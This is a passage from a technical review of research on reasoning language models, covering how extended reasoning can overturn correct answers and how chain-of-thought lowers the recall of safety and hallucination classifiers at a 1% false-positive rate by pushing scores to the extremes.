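Caldarella and colleagues provide more coherent figures. Their tests of two open language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, gave these results:

| Model and test | Correct at the end | Correct at some step, wrong at the end | Never correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
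| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 27.8% |

The middle column shows the harmful-overthinking rate. Qwen3 gave a wrong final answer on 28% of the GPQA questions for which it had a correct answer at some step. Thinking still improved its overall accuracy, which was only 37.0% when it had to answer at once.

Wasteful overthinking can occur only on questions in the first column, so that column sets an upper limit on how common it is. Chain lengths suggest that the actual rate is close to this limit. On GPQA, Qwen3's chains averaged 125.5 steps, but would have averaged 28.9 if each had stopped at its first correct answer. On AIME 2025, the averages were 372.5 and 29.9.

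Harmful overthinking was less common in the study's main experiments, which covered five models that reason about images. It affected about 10% of questions on average, and between 3.9% and 7.8% on AI2D, a test of diagram understanding. One result comes close to the cancellation in the moderation example. On VMCBench, a multiple-choice test about images, ThinkLite-VL scored almost the same without thinking (75.7%) as with it (75.1%). When thinking, the model had the right answer at some step on 84.3% of the questions, but it lost that answer on 9.2% of all questions.

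Some of these losses probably began as lucky guesses. A model that makes five independent random guesses among four options will pick the correct one at least once 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that random guessing should produce more apparent losses on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, where a lucky guess is unlikely. But among the questions that models answered correctly at some step, they lost the correct answer on 11% of the multiple-choice ones and 24% of the free-form ones.

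That is a good argument against pure chance, and the AIME results strengthen it, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. However, a model can work out two candidate answers before it has a good reason to prefer either, and a forced answer may then happen to be the right one. The AIME rate also comes from a single year's contest of 30 problems. Counting only correct answers that last for several steps, as Datta and colleagues do, would show how much of the harmful share comes from correct answers reached briefly by luck.

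The study's most dramatic result should be read with similar caution. The probability that the image models' forced answer was still correct fell to about 20% roughly 100 steps after the first correct answer. The average chain in these experiments had only about 17 steps, so the few that ran for another 100 probably came from questions the model was struggling with. The end of the curve therefore reflects harder questions than the start, and the curve exaggerates how quickly continued reasoning spoils a typical correct answer.

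### Errors late in the chain

Caldarella and colleagues collected 4,842 cases in which the image models reached a correct answer but ended with a wrong one. They had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compare the last correct answer with the final one and classify each error as visual, calculation or logical. Logical errors included contradictions and unjustified changes of answer.

Logical errors were the most common kind on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, making up 49% to 71% of cases depending on the model. Visual errors were more common on tests that depend on reading a picture closely. Calculation errors were never the largest category for any model on any test. In one case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, but later asserted that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its total to five. In another, it correctly answered that krill would decrease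 if gulls disappeared from a food web, then switched to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation.

These categories describe the reasoning that preceded a wrong answer, but they may not identify its cause. The judge was instructed to choose the best available category even in ambiguous cases. No category covered answers that had been correct only by luck, so the judge would have had to find an error in those chains too.

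Reconsidering an answer does not necessarily mean that a model is going wrong. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examines backtracking on AIME problems, where a model drops a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. Under one of its definitions, backtracking occurred in at least 93% of correct chains and nearly all wrong ones, but the timing differed. On the 2024 problems, the first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct chains and 3,000 in wrong ones, and wrong chains were also more likely to backtrack near the end.

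Late backtracking could cause errors by leading the model to abandon a correct answer, or it could be a sign that the model has not found one. Boppana and colleagues offer some support for the second explanation. When R1 answered general-knowledge questions, steps that reconsidered, backtracked or announced a sudden realization were less than half as frequent in responses where the probe was confident throughout. This suggests that such steps tend to accompany real uncertainty. However, expressions of doubt did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction.

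### Repeated runs and reworded questions

A model can also be inconsistent without changing its answer during a chain. It may answer the same prompt correctly in one run and incorrectly in another, or solve a problem in one wording and fail in another. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses "sampling stability" for similar results across repeated runs of the same prompt, and "perturbation stability" for similar results when irrelevant details of the prompt change.

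Rewording a question turns some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, much as longer thinking does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several versions of each question in GSM-8K. The median model answered 93.8% of the original questions correctly. But it failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had answered correctly, and it solved at least one rewording of 64% of those it had got wrong. The original wording didn't systematically help or hurt models, so the average score reveals little of this instability. For the median model, the original result disagreed with the result on the majority of versions for only 3.4% of questions, so most of the instability is confined to a minority of the wordings.

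The most recent models still have this problem on elementary tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts form families of four closely related versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. Those five averaged 85.8% when a model got credit for a family only if it was right on every version and every repeated attempt.

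Repetition alone explains part of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The choice of prompts also makes failures more likely, because the researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. The result shows that a model can score highly on single attempts and still answer simple questions unreliably, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter unreliable answers.

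It also does not isolate the effect of length. A repeated run makes different random choices and a variant has different content, so a failure in either may have nothing to do with how long the model thought. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite of overthinking, since extra reasoning helped with both visual perception and text and symbols, though much less with visual perception.

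Ghosal and colleagues found more direct evidence that longer reasoning makes answers less consistent. As they kept the models from stopping, the answers became more varied.

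## How much recall does reasoning cost a classifier?

A classifier that must keep false alarms rare can lose much of its recall by reasoning first. Chegini and colleagues at Apple fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to label texts as safe or unsafe. Thinking raised the model's accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But when the researchers raised the threshold in each mode until the model flagged at most 1% of the safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of the unsafe texts with thinking on, compared with 40.0% with thinking off.

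In the title of the October 2025 preprint, reasoning "can hurt" recall. The researchers changed this to "hurts" for the version published at the EACL conference in 2026. The earlier wording fits the results better, because the size of the loss varies greatly between models, test sets and prompts, and reasoning increased recall on some test sets.

### Two tasks and eleven models

The study covers safety detection and hallucination detection. In safety detection, the model decides whether a user's request or another model's response is unsafe. The nine test sets for this task contain 8,474 safe and 5,548 unsafe texts. In hallucination detection, the model reads a question, a reference text and an answer, and decides whether the reference text supports the answer. The subjects of the six test sets for this task include medical research (PubMedQA and CovidQA) and company finances (FinanceBench).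 "Yes" means "unsafe" in safety detection and "not supported" in hallucination detection.

The models fall into three groups:

- Five are conventional language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With thinking on, the prompt asks for reasoning and then a label. With thinking off, it asks only for the label.
- Three are reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For these, thinking off means empty thinking tags.
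- Three are fine-tuned detectors. One is the Llama-3-8B safety classifier, which learned from about 128,000 examples in the GuardReasoner dataset, where written-out reasoning accompanies each label. The others, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, are existing hallucination detectors.

The main results use token scores, which are the probabilities of the two label words rescaled to add up to 1. Chegini and colleagues found that on Qwen2.5-32B these two words held more than 99% of the probability on average in both modes, so the rescaling can hardly have created the gap.

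### Recall at 1% FPR

These are the results at 1% FPR, averaged over the test sets in proportion to their size:

| Model | Safety, thinking off | Safety, thinking on | Hallucination, thinking off | Hallucination, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 21.7% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 46.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 46.1% | 38.0% |
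| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 51.0% | 32.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.7% | 8.1% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| K2-Think | 39.8% | 16.1% | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 39.9% | 22.3% | 51.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 40.0% | 13.8% | – | – |
| Lynx-8B | – | – | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Lynx-70B | – | – | 55.9% | 52.7% |

Thinking reduced recall in all 19 comparisons, although it raised accuracy in 16 of them. A general bias toward negative answers cannot explain the loss, because each mode's threshold was set separately to give the same false positive rate. With thinking on, the scores separated positive from negative cases less well, and fewer positives scored above the highest-scoring negatives.

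On safety, thinking lowered recall by an average of 9 points in the five conventional models and 22 points in the three reasoning models. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on written-out reasoning similarly widened its loss from 2.3 points to 26.2. Its recall rose from 31.8% to 40.0% with thinking off and fell from 29.5% to 13.8% with thinking on, so most of the study's headline gap appeared during training. Learning to argue towards a verdict may make the final scores less informative, but the trained models may also write longer or different chains, and the study does not separate these effects. Lynx-8B does not follow the pattern, as its recall is higher than the original Llama-3-8B's with thinking on and off.

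### Stricter and looser limits

The recall gap between thinking off and thinking on usually shrinks as the allowed false positive rate (FPR) rises. For the fine-tuned safety classifier, it was 26 points at 1% FPR, 23 at 3% and 17 at 5%. At 0.1% FPR, recall was 19.8% with thinking off and 3.7% with thinking on. QwQ-32B's gap on safety was 24 points at 1% FPR and 25 at 3%, then fell to 19 at 5%.

In hallucination detection, thinking can raise recall instead of lowering it when the limit on the false positive rate (FPR) is looser. QwQ-32B caught slightly more hallucinations with thinking on than off at 3% FPR (62.0% against 61.6%), and clearly more at 5% (69.1% against 65.6%). At 15% FPR, thinking increased recall for eight of the ten models. In safety detection, all nine models still had higher recall with thinking off at 5% FPR.

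This difference also appears in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores separate the two classes across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Chegini and colleagues write that reasoning generally increases it. Their tables support that for hallucination detection, where the area rose for seven of the ten models, but not for safety detection, where it fell for seven of the nine. In safety detection, thinking usually made the scores worse at separating the classes overall, as well as among the highest scores.

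Accuracy can rise while the area falls because accuracy also depends on whether 0.5 is a good threshold. On the OpenAI Moderation test set, turning thinking on lowered the fine-tuned classifier's area from 0.950 to 0.921 but raised its accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4%. Without thinking, the classifier ranked the texts better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it. An operator could recover some of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold, so the accuracy figures overstate what thinking contributes.

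### Test sets where thinking helped

Chegini and colleagues say that recall at 1% FPR is consistently lower with thinking on across all models and datasets. This is true of the averages, but recall is higher with thinking on in 26 of the 141 combinations of model and test set. Many of those 26 differences are tiny, and some occur where the model catches almost nothing in either mode.

CovidQA is the big exception. There, thinking raised recall at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6% for QwQ-32B, from 44.0% to 79.6% for K2-Think, and from 36.2% to 79.4% for the distilled DeepSeek-R1.

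Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the very low number of false alarms. The published percentages imply that CovidQA contains 500 supported answers and 500 unsupported ones. With thinking on and the default threshold, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged 12 of the supported answers (2.4%). The 1% limit allows only 5, and raising the threshold enough to remove just 7 false alarms reduced recall from 92.0% to 70.6%. At a 3% limit, which allows 15 false alarms, recall was 93.2%.

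On PubMedQA, by contrast, thinking lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). With thinking on, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged 138 of the 500 supported answers (27.6%). Reducing that to 5, or 1%, required a threshold so high that recall fell from 95.0% to 23.6%, compared with 54.0% at the same FPR with thinking off. Thinking can therefore improve recall under a strict FPR limit if it eliminates nearly all the false alarms, but any confident ones that remain force the threshold up and reduce recall.

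On CovidQA, the five conventional and reasoning models with at least 14 billion parameters benefited, but the three smaller conventional models and both Lynx detectors lost recall.

The averages for hallucination detection depend heavily on one test set, HaluEval, which supplies about two-thirds of the cases. QwQ-32B's recall on HaluEval fell from 66.2% to 45.9% with thinking on. Its average recall across all six test sets fell from 51.8% to 39.2%, but it would have fallen only from 29.7% to 28.8% if each set counted equally. With equal weights, the distilled DeepSeek-R1's average would be 30.0% with thinking off and 30.2% with it on. The loss on safety does not depend on the weighting in this way, since QwQ-32B's average recall there would still fall from 36% to 9% with equal weights.

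### Confidence stated in words

Chegini and colleagues compared token scores with stated confidence by asking QwQ-32B to give each text a safety label and a confidence from 0 to 100. They then calculated recall at 1% FPR twice, once from the stated confidence and once from the token probabilities, using the same prompt for both.

| Source of the score | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
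| Confidence stated in words | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Thinking almost halved recall for token scores but slightly improved it for stated confidence. The researchers' conclusion that token scores are substantially better holds with thinking off. With thinking on, the two methods differed by only 1.3 points, and stated confidence did better on three of the nine test sets. On OpenAI Moderation, stated confidence caught 29.0% of the unsafe texts, compared with 6.7% for token scores.

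With stated confidence, recall was zero on five of the nine test sets with thinking off and on four with thinking on. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the numbers. If a model gives many texts the same top confidence, and these include more than 1% of the safe texts, the threshold has to go above that number and the classifier flags nothing. Token probabilities vary in much smaller steps, so such ties are less common.

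Token scores and stated confidence rank the texts in a similar order. Their rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, averaged 0.86 with thinking off and 0.81 with thinking on. Even so, with thinking off, token scores caught three times as many unsafe texts as stated confidence. The two can agree over the whole range and still differ on the few highest scores, which are the ones that matter at 1% FPR.

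### How few cases set the threshold

Recall at 1% FPR is a noisy measurement because very few negative cases determine the threshold. If a test set has 300 harmless messages, a 1% limit allows three false alarms, so the threshold is the fourth-highest score among those messages. In another sample of 300, the fourth-highest score could be quite different.

The moderation model from earlier had a recall of 59% at an FPR of exactly 1%. For test sets of different sizes, the table shows the range in which the true FPR would fall in 95% of samples if researchers used the test set to set the threshold, and the recall the model would then have.

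| Harmless messages in the test set | False alarms allowed | True FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 40% to 83% |
| 300 | 3 | 0.4% to 2.9% | 45% to 75% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 51% to 68% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 57% to 62% |

With 300 harmless messages, the same classifier could therefore appear to catch anywhere from under half to three-quarters of the harmful messages. These ranges assume the bell curves of the original example and leave out the additional error from having a limited number of harmful messages.

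Recall can change abruptly with the FPR limit, as it did on XSTest, one of the safety test sets. The published recall figures imply that XSTest has 78 harmful responses. At 1% FPR, QwQ-32B caught 71 of them with thinking off and 20 with thinking on. At 3% FPR, it caught 72 with thinking on. The apparent collapse at 1% therefore depends on a small number of safe responses with very high scores.

Chegini and colleagues give no margins of error for recall, and repeated measurements in their study differ by a few points. K2-Think's recall on ToxicChat with thinking on is 31.8% in the main results and 35.9% in the baseline of a later experiment, apparently with the same prompt. Gaps of about two points, such as those for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on safety, are therefore too small to interpret.

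The figures for Lynx-70B may be especially unreliable. Its CovidQA results appear to cover only about 150 answers, of which about 70 were supported, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows none. Its recall figures on FinanceBench are identical to those for Lynx-8B at every limit, which looks like a copying error.

However, sampling error cannot explain the overall result. If thinking made no difference, about half of the 141 comparisons should favour each mode, but 115 favour thinking off. The comparisons are not independent, since all the models judged the same texts and several of the models are closely related. Still, the large losses on safety appear in many test sets and in all three groups of models.

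### Prompts, labels and empty thoughts

The size of the loss depends on details unrelated to how well a model understands the texts, such as what else the prompt asks for. With thinking on, QwQ-32B's average recall on safety was 8.1% with the main prompt and 16.8% with the prompt that also asked for a stated confidence. With thinking off, recall was almost the same with both prompts, at 31.7% and 30.6%.

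Capital letters can have a similar effect. Chegini and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with different spellings of the labels. These are its results on BeaverTails, a test set of model responses:

| Labels | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe / Unsafe | 29.0% | 8.9% |
| SAFE / UNSAFE | 29.9% | 19.7% |
| safe / unsafe | 30.4% | 18.0% |

The direction of the effect is the same in every row, and the researchers conclude that their findings do not depend on the choice of label. But the size of the effect does depend on it. Changing the capitalization roughly doubled recall with thinking on and cut the gap from 20 points to between 10 and 12, so a single figure for how much recall reasoning loses would be misleading.

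They also tested whether one-sided arguments caused the drop in recall. They told Llama-3-8B to list reasons a text might be safe and reasons it might be unsafe before choosing a label. On AegisSafety, another safety test set, this raised recall from 15.9% to about 21%, depending slightly on which side came first, compared with 44.0% with thinking off. Considering both sides recovered only a small part of the loss, at least for this model and test set.

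Using empty thinking tags to turn thinking off may also have skewed the comparison. *S1Arena-MM* found some models less accurate with empty tags than in an official off mode. If that happened here, thinking lowers recall by more than the experiment measured. But the unfamiliar input could also make the model less certain and spread out its scores, which might raise recall at 1% FPR and make the loss from thinking look too large. The conventional models also lost recall and don't need the tags, so the tags cannot be the whole explanation. Repeating the experiment on a model with an official off switch would show how much they contribute.

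The study also compares thinking on with thinking off, but not long chains with short ones. It therefore can't show whether a classifier loses most of its recall in the first hundred tokens of reasoning or loses a little more with every additional step, and only the second would be overthinking.

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on reasoning length. They tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open moderation model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort and measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, here from 0 to 100.

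| Reasoning effort | Average output (tokens) | Average F1 on standard safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 199 | 91.2 |
| Medium | 570 | 90.6 |
| High | 1,600 | 82.8 |

The drop at high effort is large and appears on all five standard tests in the comparison. A limit on output length could also cause it, if it cut off some chains before the model gave a verdict. F1 was measured at one fixed decision rule, so it doesn't show how recall changed at 1% FPR.

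### Evidence from newer models

Chegini and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer and the largest with 70 billion. The closest thing to a replication is Na (2026), *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, which compares two guardrails, models that screen another model's inputs and outputs. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. LeanGuard, which has 395 million parameters, was trained on the same 127,465 conversations to predict labels directly. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%.

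These figures are close to the 40.0% and 13.8% for the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, which was also trained on GuardReasoner data. But LeanGuard is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text and outputs a label without generating words, and its pretraining is more recent. Its architecture or newer pretraining, rather than its lack of reasoning, could explain the difference in recall.

Na also ran a cleaner comparison by training the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same data with and without reasoning. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Reasoning lowered the F1 of another small model, T5-base, from 80.02 to 72.97, though Na puts less weight on this result because that type of model may have particular trouble generating long text before a verdict. Na reports only F1 for these pairs, and reporting recall at 1% FPR would have made them a much better replication.

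When Na generated new chains of thought for the same inputs and took a majority vote, the reasoning guardrail's verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Na concludes that the chain mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. That may explain why reasoning added so little to F1. But changes on 5% of inputs are not negligible when false alarms are limited to 1%.

Other recent studies also report F1, with mixed results. Kazemi Rad and colleagues built a guardrail from Gemma4-E4B, a small 2026 model from Google. On standard safety tests, its average F1 was 89.8 with thinking off and 90.0 with thinking on. On a test with policies not seen in training, the scores were 86.6 and 88.2. Most of the benefit came from policies that were hard to apply, where reasoning raised F1 by 7 to 9 points at two early stages of training. Performance on easy policies hardly changed. For a guardrail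 based on a smaller Nemotron model, the gain on hard policies was 23 points.

These gains fit Na's suggestion that the usual moderation tests may be too simple to reward reasoning. But reasoning can also hurt when the rules are complicated. *GMP* (2026) is a moderation benchmark in which a text can break several rules at once and the rules can change. Turning thinking on lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's F1 score from 0.57 to 0.47, and GLM-4.5 also did worse. *GMP* suggests that long reasoning led the models away from the literal rules.

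In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every Gemini, Claude and GPT model also had a higher F1 with thinking off. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested guardrails for text and images and found a much smaller difference. A 2-billion-parameter model that outputs only a label averaged 77.31, and a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 76.56, though the reasoning model was slightly ahead on several of the smaller test sets.

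None of these F1 results shows how much recall would remain under a strict limit on false alarms. That depends on how the scores rank the cases, which F1 does not measure.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. It measures how well each version's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on questions about images, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. When confidence was based on token probabilities, the instruction-following version scored 0.735 on a test of recognizing pet breeds and the reasoning version scored 0.086. On visual mathematics problems, the scores were 0.413 and −0.056. The reasoning version did better when confidence was based on agreement between repeated answers, so it still had uncertainty that its token probabilities no longer reflected.

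This supports the main finding on a newer model, though the two versions were trained differently and the task was not yes-or-no classification. It is still unknown how much reasoning reduces recall at 1% FPR in the leading commercial models of late 2026. Outsiders would struggle to measure this in the same way because their ability to turn off thinking and read token probabilities in these models is limited.

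## Why does reasoning push scores to the extremes?

A reasoning model usually reaches a verdict in its chain of thought before it writes the answer word. If the chain ends with "this message is unsafe", the word "Unsafe" is almost certain to follow. The token score then mostly reflects how well the answer fits the chain, so a wrong verdict can score as high as a right one. *The Cost of Reasoning* calls this implicit answer conditioning.

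### One chain, one verdict

With thinking off, a moderation model goes straight from the message to the answer word, and its doubt shows in how it splits the probability between "Safe" and "Unsafe". With thinking on, much of that doubt goes into which chain the model happens to write. Over all the chains it could write,

P(unsafe | message) = Σ P(chain | message) × P(unsafe | message, chain)

Suppose 70% of the possible chains conclude that a message is unsafe and give it a score of 0.99, while the other 30% conclude that it is safe and give it 0.01. The average is about 0.70, which is a fair summary of the model's uncertainty. But a single run produces only one chain, so the score is either 0.99 or 0.01.

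Now suppose 150 safe messages look slightly suspicious, and the model labels each of them a violation in 10% of its chains. Averaged over many chains, each message scores about 0.1, well below any sensible threshold. But in a single run, about 15 of them will score 0.99 and rank alongside the clear violations.

Polarisation does not reduce recall by itself. If reasoning moved every score towards 0 or 1 but kept them in the same order, the operator could move the threshold and catch the same cases. Recall at 1% FPR falls only if reasoning moves some negatives above positives near the top of the ranking.

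### Fifteen confident false alarms

A toy test set of 1,000 negatives and 100 positives shows how this can happen while accuracy improves. The table gives the number of cases in each score range.

| Score | Negatives, thinking off | Positives, thinking off | Negatives, thinking on | Positives, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.997 to 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.997 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 55 |
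| 0.5 to 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 920 | 20 | 985 | 15 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, thinking raises recall from 80% to 85% and accuracy from 90.9% to 97.3%, and lowers the FPR from 8% to 1.5%.

A 1% limit allows ten false alarms. With thinking off, a threshold of 0.8 meets the limit and catches 50 positives. With thinking on, the threshold must rise above 0.997 to exclude at least five of the 15 false alarms. That also excludes 55 positives, so recall drops to 30%.

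The result depends on how many confident false alarms remain and where they rank. If there were ten instead of 15, all of them would fit within the limit and recall would be 85%. If the 15 were randomly mixed among the 85 positives that the model detects, recall would average about 58%, which is higher than with thinking off. Thinking lowers recall most when the surviving false alarms score higher than most true positives, as they do in the table.

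### Histograms, tails and trajectories

As expected, Chegini and colleagues' score histograms show that, with thinking on, their fine-tuned Llama-3-8B gave most texts a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that it misclassified. With thinking off, scores between 0.3 and 0.7 were more common, and the model was less confident when it was wrong.

Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 look the same on a histogram, so the researchers also plotted QwQ-32B's scores on a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), where 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Thinking stretched the tails of the distributions for both safe and unsafe texts. The researchers say this directly explains the loss of recall, because more safe texts end up with very high scores. This explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the longer tail of unsafe texts. The longer safe tail raises the threshold, but more unsafe texts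 also score high enough to clear it, so recall falls only if the safe tail grows by more.

To see when the scores become extreme, Chegini and colleagues forced an answer after every token and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one safe message from ToxicChat, the original Llama-3-8B's probability rose from 9% to 99%. They then averaged such trajectories over the false alarms of several models, in both safety and hallucination detection. Each average rose steadily towards certainty, and they concluded that reasoning systematically inflates confidence in errors.

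These averages have a selection problem because they include only cases that ended as false alarms. Every trajectory therefore had to finish above 0.5, whatever reasoning does to safe messages in general. Shares chosen because they ended the year at a record high will also show a rising average price, even if share prices move at random. Selection could explain much of the rise, but not why the scores finish so close to 1, since any score above 0.5 would have qualified.

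A fairer test would follow every safe text, whatever its final score. The study's counts of changed verdicts come close to this. On the safety task, the original Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts with thinking off. Thinking corrected 705 of these and created 63 new false alarms, or about 11 corrections for each new error. That left 453 false alarms. If the counts cover all 8,474 safe texts in the study, that is still more than five times as many as a 1% limit allows.

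### Hiding the verdict

Comparing right answers with wrong ones is more informative than following wrong ones alone, because the same selection applies to both. *The Cost of Reasoning* tracked the probability of the final answer as Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about visual mathematics problems. That probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong, so the added confidence didn't help distinguish the two.

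They also tested the cause directly. They took 3,900 answers to general questions about images in which the chain mentioned the final answer, replaced every mention with a mask, and scored the same answers again. Accuracy stayed the same because the answers did not change. The table shows how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Text before the answer | Image questions | Visual mathematics |
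|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full chain | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Chain with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Chain with random words masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On the image questions, masking the stated answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality, while masking the same number of random tokens restored little. This is the best evidence that stating the answer causes the problem. The result for mathematics is weaker. Masking may remove numbers that the solution needs, and a chain can make its answer obvious without stating it.

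A brief explanation that ends in a verdict seems to be enough to push scores to the extremes. On the image questions, the chains averaged only 49 tokens, and across the models tested, longer chains went with lower confidence, even after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right. If the same is true of safety classifiers, much of their loss of recall comes from reasoning at all rather than reasoning for too long.

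Language models that grade other models' responses show a similar loss of spread. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score responses from 1 to 9 and examined the probability they gave each score. When GPT-4o explained its judgment before scoring, the standard deviation of its score distribution on one benchmark fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with the full score range scaled to 1. Explanations narrowed the spread in all 12 comparisons.

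The narrower spread of scores often made the judges worse. Llama-3.1-8B chose the better of two responses 79.3% of the time when it scored each one directly and the researchers used its average score, but 72.7% of the time when it wrote an explanation first. The smaller models did better with an explanation when they had to name the better response instead of scoring each one. In that harder task, the reasoning apparently helped more than the loss of information from the scores hurt.

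### The empty middle in document ranking

Search systems use the same kind of score to rank documents. A typical system retrieves about a hundred passages, and a second model, called a reranker, puts them in order. A pointwise reranker reads one passage at a time and answers "true" if it is relevant to the query or "false" if not. The system then sorts the passages by the probability the reranker assigns to "true".

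Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained pairs of Qwen2.5 models on the same 386,000 or so examples. One model in each pair learned only the labels, and the other also learned to write the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had produced for each label. The researchers tested them on MS MARCO, which consists of ordinary web searches, and BRIGHT, where finding the right passage takes reasoning. Their measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a reranker for putting the most relevant passages at the top of the first ten results. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models, with the share of middling scores taken from DL19, one of the MS MARCO test sets:

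| Reranker | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | MS MARCO | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 11.4% | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Trained to reason, thinking on | Almost none | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Trained to reason, thinking off | 21.4% | 58.8 | 30.8 |
| Trained to reason, average of eight chains | 20% | 59.2 | 30.7 |

With reasoning, almost no scores fell in the middle of the range. In one case, the query asked how to help a jammed finger, and the passage compared jammed fingers with broken ones, mentioning a splint only in passing. The reasoning chain described the passage as "somewhat relevant", treated that as enough, and ended with the answer "true". The passage scored 0.999 with reasoning and 0.374 with the model trained only on labels.

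Averaging the scores from eight chains restored mid-range scores, as the formula above predicts, and improved the ranking. But the lack of mid-range scores cannot be the whole problem, because the model trained only on labels had fewer of them than the reasoning model with thinking off, yet it was better at ranking passages and at classifying them as relevant or not.

Turning thinking off did not always help either. It lowered the BRIGHT score of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from 15.6 to 11.6. When a model would otherwise struggle with the task, reasoning can be worth using even though it pushes scores to the extremes.

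Relevance ranking closely resembles safety detection, because the top ten results and recall at 1% FPR both depend on the order of the highest scores. However, relevance comes in degrees, and NDCG@10 is higher when a very relevant passage ranks above a fairly relevant one. The safety test sets have only two labels, so a safety classifier loses information about its uncertainty rather than about how harmful a text is.

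### How much of the gap can training remove?

In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better training removes the gap between reasoning and direct rerankers, as it should if polarised scores were just a side effect of poor training. They used Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's chains, the reasoning rerankers still scored lower than direct ones in 20 of 21 comparisons. Increasing model size narrowed the gap only up to a point. On DL19, it was 11.3 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 3.1 and 4.8 for the three larger ones. A Llama model also ranked passages better without reasoning.

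The researchers then tried three repairs on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters:

- Reinforcement learning rewarded the reasoning model for correct labels. Its classification accuracy then matched or exceeded that of direct scoring in eight of nine comparisons.
- Finer labels, from 0 to 4, taught the model about partial relevance. The direct model got these labels too.
- A separate scorer read the query, the passage and the finished chain, and produced only the score.

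The reasoning models still ranked passages less well after each repair, and Chen, Liu and colleagues emphasize that the gap persisted. Their published figures also show that it shrank considerably:

| Repair | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 6.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Separate scorer | 6.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Finer labels (DL19 and DL20 only) | 8.4 points | 4.9 points |

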